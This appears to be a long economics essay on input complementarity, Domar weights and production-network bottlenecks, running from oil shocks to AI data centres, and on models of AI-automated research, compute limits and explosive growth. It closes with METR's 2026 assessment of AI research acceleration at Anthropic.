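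The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small rise in an industry's productivity raises total output by the size of the rise times the industry's Domar weight. For small changes in several industries at once,

$$\Delta\log Y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta\log A_i$$

where λᵢ is the Domar weight of industry i and Aᵢ is its productivity. If the mill becomes 1 percent more productive, it can make the same flour with 1 percent fewer resources. That frees resources worth 40 cents, or 0.4 percent of GDP. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which every resource already goes where it is most valuable. Moving a few resources between industries then makes no difference to output, so the calculation can ignore it.

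Hulten's theorem is convenient because it relies on sales, which statisticians record, but it ignores how easily buyers can replace a product. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. According to the theorem, equal falls in their productivity would reduce total output equally. That is right for a very small fall but hard to believe for a large one, since shoppers can go to another store but a factory can't run without power.

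### An input worth 1 percent of costs

Suppose an input accounts for 1 percent of costs, and σ between this input and everything else is 0.1. Its supply stays fixed while the quantity of everything else rises by a factor g. Output relative to its starting level is then

$$Y = \left(0.01 + 0.99\,g^{-9}\right)^{-1/9}$$

The exponent −9 is (σ − 1)/σ at σ = 0.1. The table compares the result with Hulten's theorem applied to the initial weights.

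| Other inputs | Output | Output according to Hulten's theorem | Scarce input's cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.99 | 84% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.97 | 99.5% |

When all the other inputs double, output rises 64 percent instead of 99 percent. However much they grow, output never exceeds about 1.67 times its starting level, the limit the finite-gain formula gives when the growing inputs have a cost share of 99 percent. The two output columns hardly differ in the second row, so an economist who had seen only small changes would have little warning of this limit.

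The theorem fails because the weights change as the other inputs grow. When all the other inputs have doubled, the scarce input's relative price has risen about a thousandfold, and it accounts for 84 percent of buyers' costs. Increasing the other inputs by another 1 percent then raises output by only 0.16 percent.

The thousandfold price rise is a sign that the example leaves out people's ability to make more of the scarce input when its price rises. Suppose workers make all the inputs and can move freely between them, and productivity doubles for everything except the scarce input. Output then rises 98 percent, and less than 2 percent of the workforce is needed to make enough of the scarce input. The ceiling on output is about 167 times the starting level, instead of 1.67 times.

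### The second-order term

Baqaee and Farhi improve on Hulten's theorem by adding a term for the change in the weights. If only industry i's productivity changes,

$$\Delta\log Y \approx \lambda_i\,\Delta\log A_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda_i}{d\log A_i}\,(\Delta\log A_i)^2$$

The first term comes from Hulten's theorem. The second depends on how the industry's Domar weight responds to its productivity. When products are complements, the weight rises as the industry's productivity falls, so output losses are larger and output gains smaller than the theorem implies.

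In a simple economy without intermediate goods, the derivative is λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ) if workers can't change industries and λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1) if they can. At σ = 0.1, the first is ten times the second. With the same σ, if productivity falls by 10 percent in an industry with a Domar weight of 4 percent, output falls by 0.42 percent according to Hulten's theorem. The improved formula gives 0.44 percent if workers can move and 0.61 percent if they can't. The exact loss when they can't move is 0.68 percent, so the improved formula still underestimates it.

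In a real network, the loss also depends on who uses the product. If only some goods need oil, consumers can switch to others, but if nearly all goods need it, they can't, so the loss depends on how easily firms can use less of it.

Baqaee and Farhi built a model from 1960–2005 data on 88 US industries, excluding government. They set σ at 0.9 between consumer goods, 0.5 between labour and intermediate goods, and almost zero between different intermediate goods. In the model, each industry's productivity rises and falls at random by as much as it did in the data. These swings lower average output because bad years reduce output more than good years raise it. If workers can't change industries, the loss is 0.23 percent with swings of the size seen over one year and 1.3 percent with those seen over four years. If workers can move freely, the losses are about 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

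In the data, Domar weights (each industry's sales divided by GDP) fluctuate about as much as in the version of the model where workers cannot change industries, and much more than in the version where they can. This is reasonable evidence that inputs are strong complements in the short run. But in the model, all the fluctuation comes from productivity, while shifts in demand may have caused some of the fluctuation in the data.

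In the model, a large fall in the productivity of oil and gas extraction does far more damage than a similar fall in retail trade, even though the two industries have about the same sales. Almost every industry uses oil and gas. Extraction also buys relatively few intermediate goods, so diverting materials to it does little to raise its output.

### Oil in the 1970s and long-run growth

Baqaee and Farhi apply the second-order formula to the oil crises of the 1970s. The price of a barrel of oil rose from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, after the exporters' group OPEC cut production, Iran went through a revolution and Iraq invaded Iran. By 1980, world crude oil production was about 13 percent below trend.

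Oil accounted for 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. But oil's share had risen to 7.6 percent by 1979. The average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, gives a loss of 0.61 percent. Using the average captures the second-order term without an estimate of σ.

If the shortfall caused the whole rise in oil's share, the CES formula implies that σ between oil and everything else was about 0.08, close to the value in the worked example. Buyers who feared worse shortages may also have driven up the price, in which case σ was higher. A loss of 0.61 percent is still modest for such a famous crisis, but the calculation leaves out the responses of employment and investment, which would probably have made the loss larger.

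The same reasoning applies to slow changes. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US TFP grew 68 percent between 1948 and 2014. If every industry's productivity had followed the same path but the Domar weights had stayed at their 1948 values, TFP would have grown 87 percent. The shift of sales toward industries with slow productivity growth, known as Baumol's cost disease, therefore reduced growth by about a fifth. The calculation includes the effects of both prices and incomes, so it doesn't depend on separating them as Comin and colleagues did. However, it takes each industry's productivity as given, and some industries might have improved at a different pace if they had stayed larger or smaller.

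### How easily firms replace one supplier's product with another's

The near-zero σ between intermediate goods in Baqaee and Farhi's model comes from Enghin Atalay's *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (2017), which used data on what 30 US industries bought from one another between 1997 and 2013. When the relative price of lumber rises, lumber's share of a furniture maker's spending on intermediate goods rises almost in proportion, which means that furniture makers hardly cut back on lumber. If σ were 1, they would cut back enough to keep that share unchanged.

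A simple comparison of prices and spending can mislead, because new technology may change both. Atalay therefore looked at price changes that followed swings in US military spending, which affect some industries, such as shipbuilding and its suppliers, much more than most. The resulting estimates of σ are around −0.1, with a 90 percent confidence interval that extends up to about 0.2. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, so Atalay uses 0.1. The estimated elasticity between intermediate goods as a whole and a firm's own capital and labour is much higher, at 0.8 to 0.9, but it is so imprecise that the true value could easily be 1.

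With σ at 0.1, Atalay attributes 83 percent of the variation in US output growth to shocks that hit single industries, and the rest to shocks common to all of them. With every elasticity set to 1, the share from single-industry shocks is 21 percent. When inputs are complements, a drop in one industry's output also lowers its customers' output, so industries can rise and fall together without a common shock. The increase from 21 to 83 percent is in the share of variation that comes from single industries, and doesn't mean that complements make fluctuations four times as large.

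These estimates are based on changes from one year to the next. Measured over two years, σ is somewhat higher, and firms presumably find more alternatives over ten. Atalay's main estimate also uses the same σ for every industry, although some can surely switch materials more easily than others. That estimate is for whole industries. A firm that loses one steel supplier can usually buy from another, so a single firm's failure does much less harm than an industry-wide shortage.

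### How intermediate goods multiply gains and losses

Suppose every industry becomes 1 percent more productive and intermediate goods account for half of gross output. Output rises 1 percent, which provides 1 percent more intermediate goods. These raise output by another half a percent, then a quarter of a percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. This is also why Domar weights add up to more than 1.

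Jones uses this multiplier to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. If intermediate goods' share of gross output is v and capital's share of income is α, the long-run multiplier is

$$\frac{1}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

The factor 1/(1 − α) is the multiplier from capital accumulation in Zeira's model. With v at one half and α at one third, the combined multiplier is 3, so doubling every industry's productivity raises output per worker eightfold. Without intermediate goods, the multiplier is 1.5, and the same doubling raises output per worker only 2.8-fold.

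Losses compound in the same way. In Jones's example, thieves take half of what every firm produces. They take half the steel from the steel plant, half the cars from the car plant and half the pizzas from the shop that delivers by car, so the steel is in effect stolen three times.

Complementarity makes the losses worse, but how much worse depends on whether resources can move between industries. Suppose ten equally important inputs are combined in fixed proportions, and the industry making one of them is only a tenth as productive as the other nine. If each industry gets the same resources, output is 10 percent of what it would be if all ten were equally productive. If resources can move, the weak industry takes a little over half of them and output is 53 percent, which is still a large loss but a much smaller one.

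Weak links matter less in Jones's calculations than one might expect. In the main scenario, which uses data from US, Chinese and Indian factories, intermediate goods multiply the income gap between a rich and a poor country by 5.5 when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, and by 6.8 when σ is almost zero. In some of the other scenarios, stronger complementarity slightly reduces the gap. The main scenario also greatly overstates the income gap, making the rich country 29 times as rich as the poor one. In 2000, the United States was about 9 times as rich as China and 15 times as rich as India. The multiplier is more reliable than the predicted income gap because it depends mainly on the share of intermediate goods, which countries measure directly.

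Jones argues that, because of complementarity, one well-chosen reform can't make a poor country rich, even with a large multiplier. If a chain has several weak links, strengthening one or two does little. A gain in a single industry also doesn't get the full multiplier of 3, which applies when all industries improve together.

### Uneven progress among suppliers

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) propose a different way for weak suppliers to hold back growth. In their model, an industry's chance of innovating depends on how advanced all its inputs are. A carmaker with excellent sensors and engine software still can't produce a good electric car if batteries are poor. Uneven progress among suppliers therefore slows the customer's productivity growth. The model combines goods with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which keeps cost shares fixed, so the slowdown doesn't come from rising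 cost shares as it does in Baqaee and Farhi's work.

Acemoglu and colleagues test this with data on 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For each five-year period, they compare an industry's TFP growth with the average and the variance of TFP growth among its suppliers. Of two industries whose suppliers improved equally fast on average, the one whose suppliers improved more unevenly tended to have slower TFP growth. The result also holds when they add 42 industries outside manufacturing for 1987–2007.

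Productivity growth also became more uneven across suppliers over time. The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled, from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006. Productivity grew quickly in computers, storage devices and semiconductors, while industries such as pharmaceuticals, organic chemicals and turbine generators lagged. If the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 would, by these estimates, have averaged 6.5 percent instead of 3.3 percent. (These are probably five-year rates, because the regressions use growth over five years.) On these figures, uneven progress accounts for most of the slowdown in manufacturing.

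A common cause, such as a new production technique, could have affected suppliers and customers at once. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predict the unevenness among US suppliers from TFP growth in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and get nearly the same result. They also find a similar pattern in patents, but they call the size of the effect suggestive and far from definitive.

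The more serious problem is the data. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, note that the dataset behind the result looks very different from others and lacks both the well-known speed-up in US productivity in the mid-1990s and the slowdown a decade later. When they repeat the analysis with better data, uneven progress among suppliers appears, if anything, to be good for growth. Their data divide the economy into fewer industries, which could hide gaps between suppliers, so the reversal isn't conclusive. But because the result changes sign with the dataset, it is weak support for any estimate of how much growth the economy has lost.

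Future data could test the theory's prediction that aggregate productivity should start growing rapidly if lagging industries catch up. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the researchers calling their own forecast perhaps rash.

### Memory chips and grid connections in 2026

The companies building AI data centres in 2026 ran short of memory chips and connections to the electricity grid despite heavy spending. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that six major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chip supply chains, power grids and specialised labour.

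Memory chip prices rose, as one would expect for an input that is hard to replace. The owner of a computer-services business in Baltimore reported that chips which had sold for $100 cost $300 six months later. O'Trakoun (2026) explains in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that the effects are easiest to find in producer prices because businesses do most of the investing. But higher memory costs also reached buyers of consumer electronics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices for data-centre inputs and software rose enough to raise overall US inflation.

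A small shortage can triple a price. With σ at 0.1, the relative price of memory triples when its supply falls only about 10 percent behind that of other inputs. With σ at 0.5, supply would have to fall 42 percent behind. Price data alone therefore can't show how much the shortage reduced output.

Some of the cost fell on buyers who had nothing to do with AI. A business owner in Baltimore advised small companies that a memory upgrade was barely worth the price and that they might do better to buy a new computer. Hulten's theorem gives only the effect on total output, so it can't show which buyers go without.

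A power shortage may hardly affect prices or cost shares, because developers often wait in a queue for a grid connection instead of bidding for one. A Domar weight based on what developers pay would then understate how much output a connection makes possible.

Neither shortage stopped construction. Carollo and colleagues found that investment in data centres had surged and would probably rise further.

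### How long such limits last

The worse a shortage gets, the more firms can earn by ending it. In the worked example, doubling the scarce input would raise output by about 0.1 percent at the start, but by 22 percent once everything else has doubled. Firms then have a strong reason to build new factories, redesign products or look for a substitute.

How strongly a scarce input limits output over time depends on how far σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, rises. If the other inputs grow 3 percent a year, the scarce one doesn't grow at all, and σ is 0.1, the scarce input's share of costs rises from 1 to 10 percent in about 9 years and reaches 50 percent after 17. With σ at 0.5, it takes 80 years to reach 10 percent. Atalay's estimates cover only a year or two, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

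Oil's share of world GDP peaked at about 7.5 percent around 1980, then fell to about 4 percent by 1982 and about 1 percent by 1999, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. The share fell partly because Saudi Arabia flooded the market in the 1980s to protect its sales. Batteries took longer to develop. Acemoglu and colleagues date the invention of the lithium-ion battery to 1973, but Toyota's first hybrid car still used an older type in 1997.

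The memory shortage looks more like the oil case, because chipmakers already know how to make more memory and high prices pay for new factories. But it will not end at once, because chip factories take years to build. The shortage of grid connections may last longer, because connections require permits and skilled electrical work as well as equipment. If machines can't do the electrical work, the number of skilled workers will limit new connections, even if more factories are built.

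## Unautomated steps in research

The supply of electricians and chip factories limits how quickly people can use existing knowledge. Over decades, growth depends on new knowledge, and research also consists of tasks that depend on one another. A drug company has to choose a molecule, make it, and test it in cells, then animals, then people. If software makes choosing the molecule almost free, the company still has to wait for the trials.

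### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that turns research inputs and existing knowledge into new knowledge. A common version is

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

A is now the stock of knowledge, Ȧ is the knowledge research adds each year, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (unrelated to Jones and Tonetti's Φ) measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

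Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θRᶺ/A¹⁻ᵠ, or in plainer notation

$$g_A = \frac{\theta R^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so each further 1 percent improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists summarise this as ideas getting harder to find. Growth then stays constant only if research effort keeps growing, at a rate g_R that satisfies

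$$g_A = \frac{\lambda g_R}{1-\phi}$$

Models with this property are called semi-endogenous. Research causes growth in them, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. Suppose λ is 1, φ is −1 and research effort grows 4 percent a year. Knowledge then grows 2 percent a year. If research effort instead stayed constant from then on, the growth rate of knowledge would halve within 25 years.

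### One round of automation

Aghion and colleagues put their task model inside this equation. To isolate the effect of research, they assume that people make all goods, so Y = AL and income per person grows as fast as knowledge. Research consists of many tasks with σ below 1. Machines do a share β of them, and S researchers do the rest. The algebra from the goods model then gives

$$\dot{A} = A^{\phi}\left[(BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (CS)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

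where B and C again measure how much each machine and each researcher counts. As the economy accumulates machines, researchers become the scarce input, and the equation approaches

$$\dot{A} = A^{\phi}CS$$

Suppose people did every research task until now, and machines suddenly take over half of them. At σ = 0.5, C rises from 1 to 4. With φ at −1 and the number of researchers growing 4 percent a year, income growth jumps from 2 to 8 percent. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so growth falls to 4 percent after ten years, 2.8 percent after 25 and 2.2 percent after 50. Income per person ends up twice as high as it would have been, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

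Automation would raise growth permanently if φ were exactly 1, because ideas would then never get harder to find. Older growth models assumed that φ is 1, and they imply that growth rises whenever the number of researchers does.

### Automation that continues or finishes

If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, C grows at x/(1 − σ), as it did in the goods model. Long-run growth becomes

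$$g_A = \frac{\frac{x}{1-\sigma} + g_S}{1-\phi}$$

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With x at 1 percent, σ at 0.5 and φ at −1, automation adds one percentage point to growth. A constant number of researchers could then sustain growth of 1 percent a year forever, because ever more of them work on each remaining task. This matters for countries with shrinking populations, where the number of researchers can't keep growing.

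Once machines do every research task, the equation becomes

$$\dot{A} = KA^{\phi}$$

More knowledge raises output, higher output funds more machines, and those machines produce more knowledge. Aghion and colleagues prove that income becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero. They illustrate this with a simpler equation in which knowledge takes the place of machines. Growth starts at rate g₀ and rises in proportion to Aᵠ, becoming infinite after 1/(φg₀) years. If growth starts at 2 percent, this takes 100 years when φ is 0.5 and 500 years when φ is 0.1.

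With φ at −1, as in the examples above, growth slows instead, even though machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to the explosion, since several studies suggest that innovation is getting harder. This may be partly because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and an AI system could absorb far more of the literature. But if good ideas are running out, AI would not change how many are left to find.

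### When partial automation is enough

With σ below 1, any fixed set of human research tasks prevents an explosion. At σ = 1 it doesn't. Aghion and colleagues give research and goods production Cobb–Douglas forms, with β as the weight of automated research tasks and α as the weight of automated goods tasks. If the exponent on knowledge in goods production is a, growth explodes when

$$\frac{a}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\beta}{1-\phi} > 1$$

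The condition multiplies the two halves of a loop. One percent more knowledge eventually raises the capital stock by a/(1 − α) percent, and 1 percent more capital eventually raises knowledge by β/(1 − φ) percent. If the product is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the last. (Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the chapter's proof as wrong, but Philip Trammell supplied a correct one, so the result stands.)

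The table shows how much of research machines would have to do for growth to explode when a is 1.

| Automated share of goods tasks (α) | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 33% | 65% | impossible |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The first row roughly matches today's US capital share. Automating goods production lowers the threshold for research, because each new idea then adds enough output to fund many more machines. However, the table applies only at σ = 1, and the evidence on goods production points to a lower value. If σ is above 1, growth in the model explodes even without further automation, since accumulating machines can make up for a lack of researchers. That is one reason Aghion and colleagues consider complementary research tasks the natural case.

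### Limits that remain after people leave

Inputs other than human labor can limit research. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face a limit set by thermodynamics. In one of their examples, an AI system improves its own cognitive abilities without limit, but output still doesn't explode if physical tasks are essential and their productivity has a maximum.

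Automation could also weaken firms' incentive to do research. An appendix to the chapter divides each innovation into a step that machines can do and a step that needs people. As the machine step gets faster, each new product displaces the last one sooner, so a firm earns less from employing people on the other step. In the extreme case, research stops.

In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model how AI affects the kind of research that firms choose. In their model, AI at first encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can lead to radical innovations. Beyond some level of automation, firms may switch to safer, incremental work because rivals would overtake a radical innovation too soon for it to be profitable. The paper also cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who adopted AI published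 about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 percent. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the comparison probably overstates AI's effect on their output.

### Putting a size on faster research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) offers a framework that maps changes in AI's capabilities to research outcomes. Models of explosive growth are of little help to a laboratory that wants to predict what AI will do for it next year. The framework quantifies what the paper calls the marginal returns to intelligence, and the paper proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities in each field. Here too, research steps that are hard to improve limit the gain.

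Cost shares give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for a share s of a research budget g times cheaper. If the laboratory can spend the savings on any task, the CES formula implies that its research output rises by the factor

$$\left[(1-s) + s\,g^{\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

At σ = 0.5, the factors are:

| Share of the research budget that AI affects | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper | Free |
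|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

If AI affects half the budget, a further tenfold fall in its cost raises research output by about 40 percent. Extending AI from 50 to 90 percent of the budget, at the original tenfold saving, nearly triples output. Higher benchmark scores on tasks AI already does well are therefore weak evidence of progress in that field. A drug company that spends most of its money on clinical trials is closer to the first row of the table than the last.

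The formula assumes that people can reallocate the budget freely, but time also limits research. A study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, however many laboratories work on it. Even a sixfold rise in research output comes from only one round of automation, so its effect on growth fades in a semi-endogenous model.

### Research fields that feed one another

The models so far have a single stock of knowledge, but progress in one field can speed up another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields. Automation sets off a technological feedback loop, in which progress in each field speeds up others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

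A simplified model with software and chips shows how the feedback loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research, and its research capacity is the quality of its software times the available computing power. Because ideas get harder to find, a 1 percent rise in research capacity eventually improves software by 0.8 percent. That improvement raises capacity by another 0.8 percent, which improves software by a further 0.64 percent, and so on. The gains shrink each round, so the total rise in capacity levels off at 5 percent.

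If AI also does 5 percent of the tasks in chip research, with σ at 1, and 1 percent more research effort eventually makes chips 2 percent better, AI's contribution adds 0.1 percent to computing power in each round. Each round is then 0.9 times as large as the one before, instead of 0.8 times, and the total doubles to 10 percent. If a 1 percent rise in research capacity also makes the economy rich enough to buy 0.15 percent more chips, each round is 1.05 times as large as the one before, and growth explodes, though none of the three channels would have been enough alone.

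In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fit to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other fields leads to infinite output within six years. The date deserves little weight, because a real economy would run into physical limits long before then. But the simulation does show how little automation other fields may need once software research is fully automated.

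### Why fast automation can overcome weak links

When σ is below 1, human tasks prevent explosive growth if the set of those tasks is fixed or shrinks at a steady pace. But Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

In a model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pace of automation depends on AI itself. Research tasks are complements, and a 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Through the same crowding effect as before, research effort then rises by μ/(1 − σ) percent, as long as AI's own work doesn't run short.

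Suppose a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually improves the technology by 1.5 percent, and σ is 0.5. If μ is 0.3, a 1 percent improvement in the technology raises research effort by 0.6 percent, which leads to a further improvement of 0.9 percent, so each round is smaller than the last. If μ is 0.4, the further improvement is 1.2 percent and growth explodes, although people still have something to do at every moment until then. Even if σ is 0, growth explodes when μ is above about 0.67.

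Jones and Tonetti's feedback loop works similarly. The models therefore disagree mainly about how quickly better AI removes weak links, and less about whether weak links exist. Nobody has a good estimate of μ, and it need not be constant. If the last human tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, as Moravec's paradox suggests for physical work, μ falls as automation proceeds, and an explosion that has begun can die out.

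The proviso about AI's own work also matters. In the same model, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the research input from each unit of computing power by η percent. If computing power is fixed and tasks are complementary, research effort can't keep growing faster than that input, so in the example above η would also have to exceed 0.67.

Research may also be hard to divide up. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that standard models assume every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.5, for example, progress speeds up by 41 percent whether the number of researchers goes from ten to 20 or from ten billion to 20 billion. A speedup that large is hard to believe in the second case, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. The article still describes an eventual explosion as probable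 once research is automated.

### Computing power for experiments

These questions are most pressing in AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But researchers have to test new algorithms by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for running the AIs that do the research and for the final training of a new model.

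The main dispute is over whether experiments will limit research output. People who expect them to say that ideas eventually need large tests. Others reply that better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Suppose research labour and computing power initially have equal cost shares, and computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour. The effect on research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two:

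| Elasticity between computing power and labour | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI that fully replaces human researchers would cause explosive progress in algorithms without additional computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If it is below 1, the condition is φ > 1, which they find implausible. It would mean that ideas get easier to find as knowledge accumulates, and that even a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion.

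The paper then estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The method resembles the one for machines and workers, with computing power in place of machines. The estimate is 2.58, so computing power and labour seem easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu's other specification assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the most advanced models. The input is then the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power used to train a leading model. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

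The same data can imply that computing is a substitute for labour or a complement to it, depending on whether the input is defined as computation or as experiments. Suppose a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, leading models come to need 100 times as much of it, and laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. Computation has become cheaper and its share has risen, so it is a substitute for labour if it is the input. But an experiment at full scale is now ten times more expensive relative to wages, so if experiments are the input, the same rise in share makes them complements to labour.

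The standard errors are too small to explain the gap between the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10, so better statistics on the same variables wouldn't close it. Resolving it requires finding out whether researchers can learn from small experiments what they would learn from large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were always as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many tests, but each test would still need more computing power as models grow. The limit would loosen only if AI found ways to learn from tests that keep shrinking relative to the leading models.

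The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power over time, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate. With a fixed ratio, the number of full-scale experiments never changes in the data, so the regression actually tracks how staff numbers moved with training computing power and relative prices. Neither estimate seems strong enough to change anyone's view much.

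Later models haven't resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out limits from experiments. In Davidson and colleagues' network, automated research can improve chips and a richer economy can buy more of them. This could get around the limits, but factories take time to build. An explosion in software alone would have to happen before the new chips arrive.

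### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether AI had sped up its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on model performance, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

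METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

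Different reasonable methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this lower estimate could be because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than the internal index implied, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first explanation would mean that part of the apparent acceleration never happened.

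METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

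### How much faster the researchers would have to work

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger change in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in the estimate and in AI's share of the speed-up.

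Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra combines the two in a Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, so research effort rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, Cotra settles on roughly 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

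The calculation uses an elasticity of 1. With Whitfill and Wu's figure of 2.58, the initial speed-up in labour would only need to be about 3 to 6 times. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed computing power, no amount of AI labour could more than double research effort. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, either experiments limit research less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic had much more computing power for experiments.

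Tadepalli (2026) examines the second possibility in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli models research output as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. Allowing for the extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is consistent with METR's finding about computing power for training, because experiments and training have separate budgets.

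In that formula, making research 2.5 times as productive takes 5.3 times as much labour if computing power for experiments stays on its old path. If computing power also rises to twice its old path, it takes three times as much labour, and labour accounts for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the gain between labour and computing power works reasonably well at an elasticity of 1, but it would be almost meaningless if the two were strong complements, because removing either the AI labour or the extra computing power would undo most of the acceleration.

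Staff estimates and counts of code can also exaggerate the speed-up if researchers' other work limits their output. Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding then helps only up to a point. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on choosing questions and interpreting results, and neither can substitute for the other, instant coding would at most double their output. If the volume of code much more than doubles, some of the extra code probably adds little to research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

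Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier sustained rate of progress, when AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

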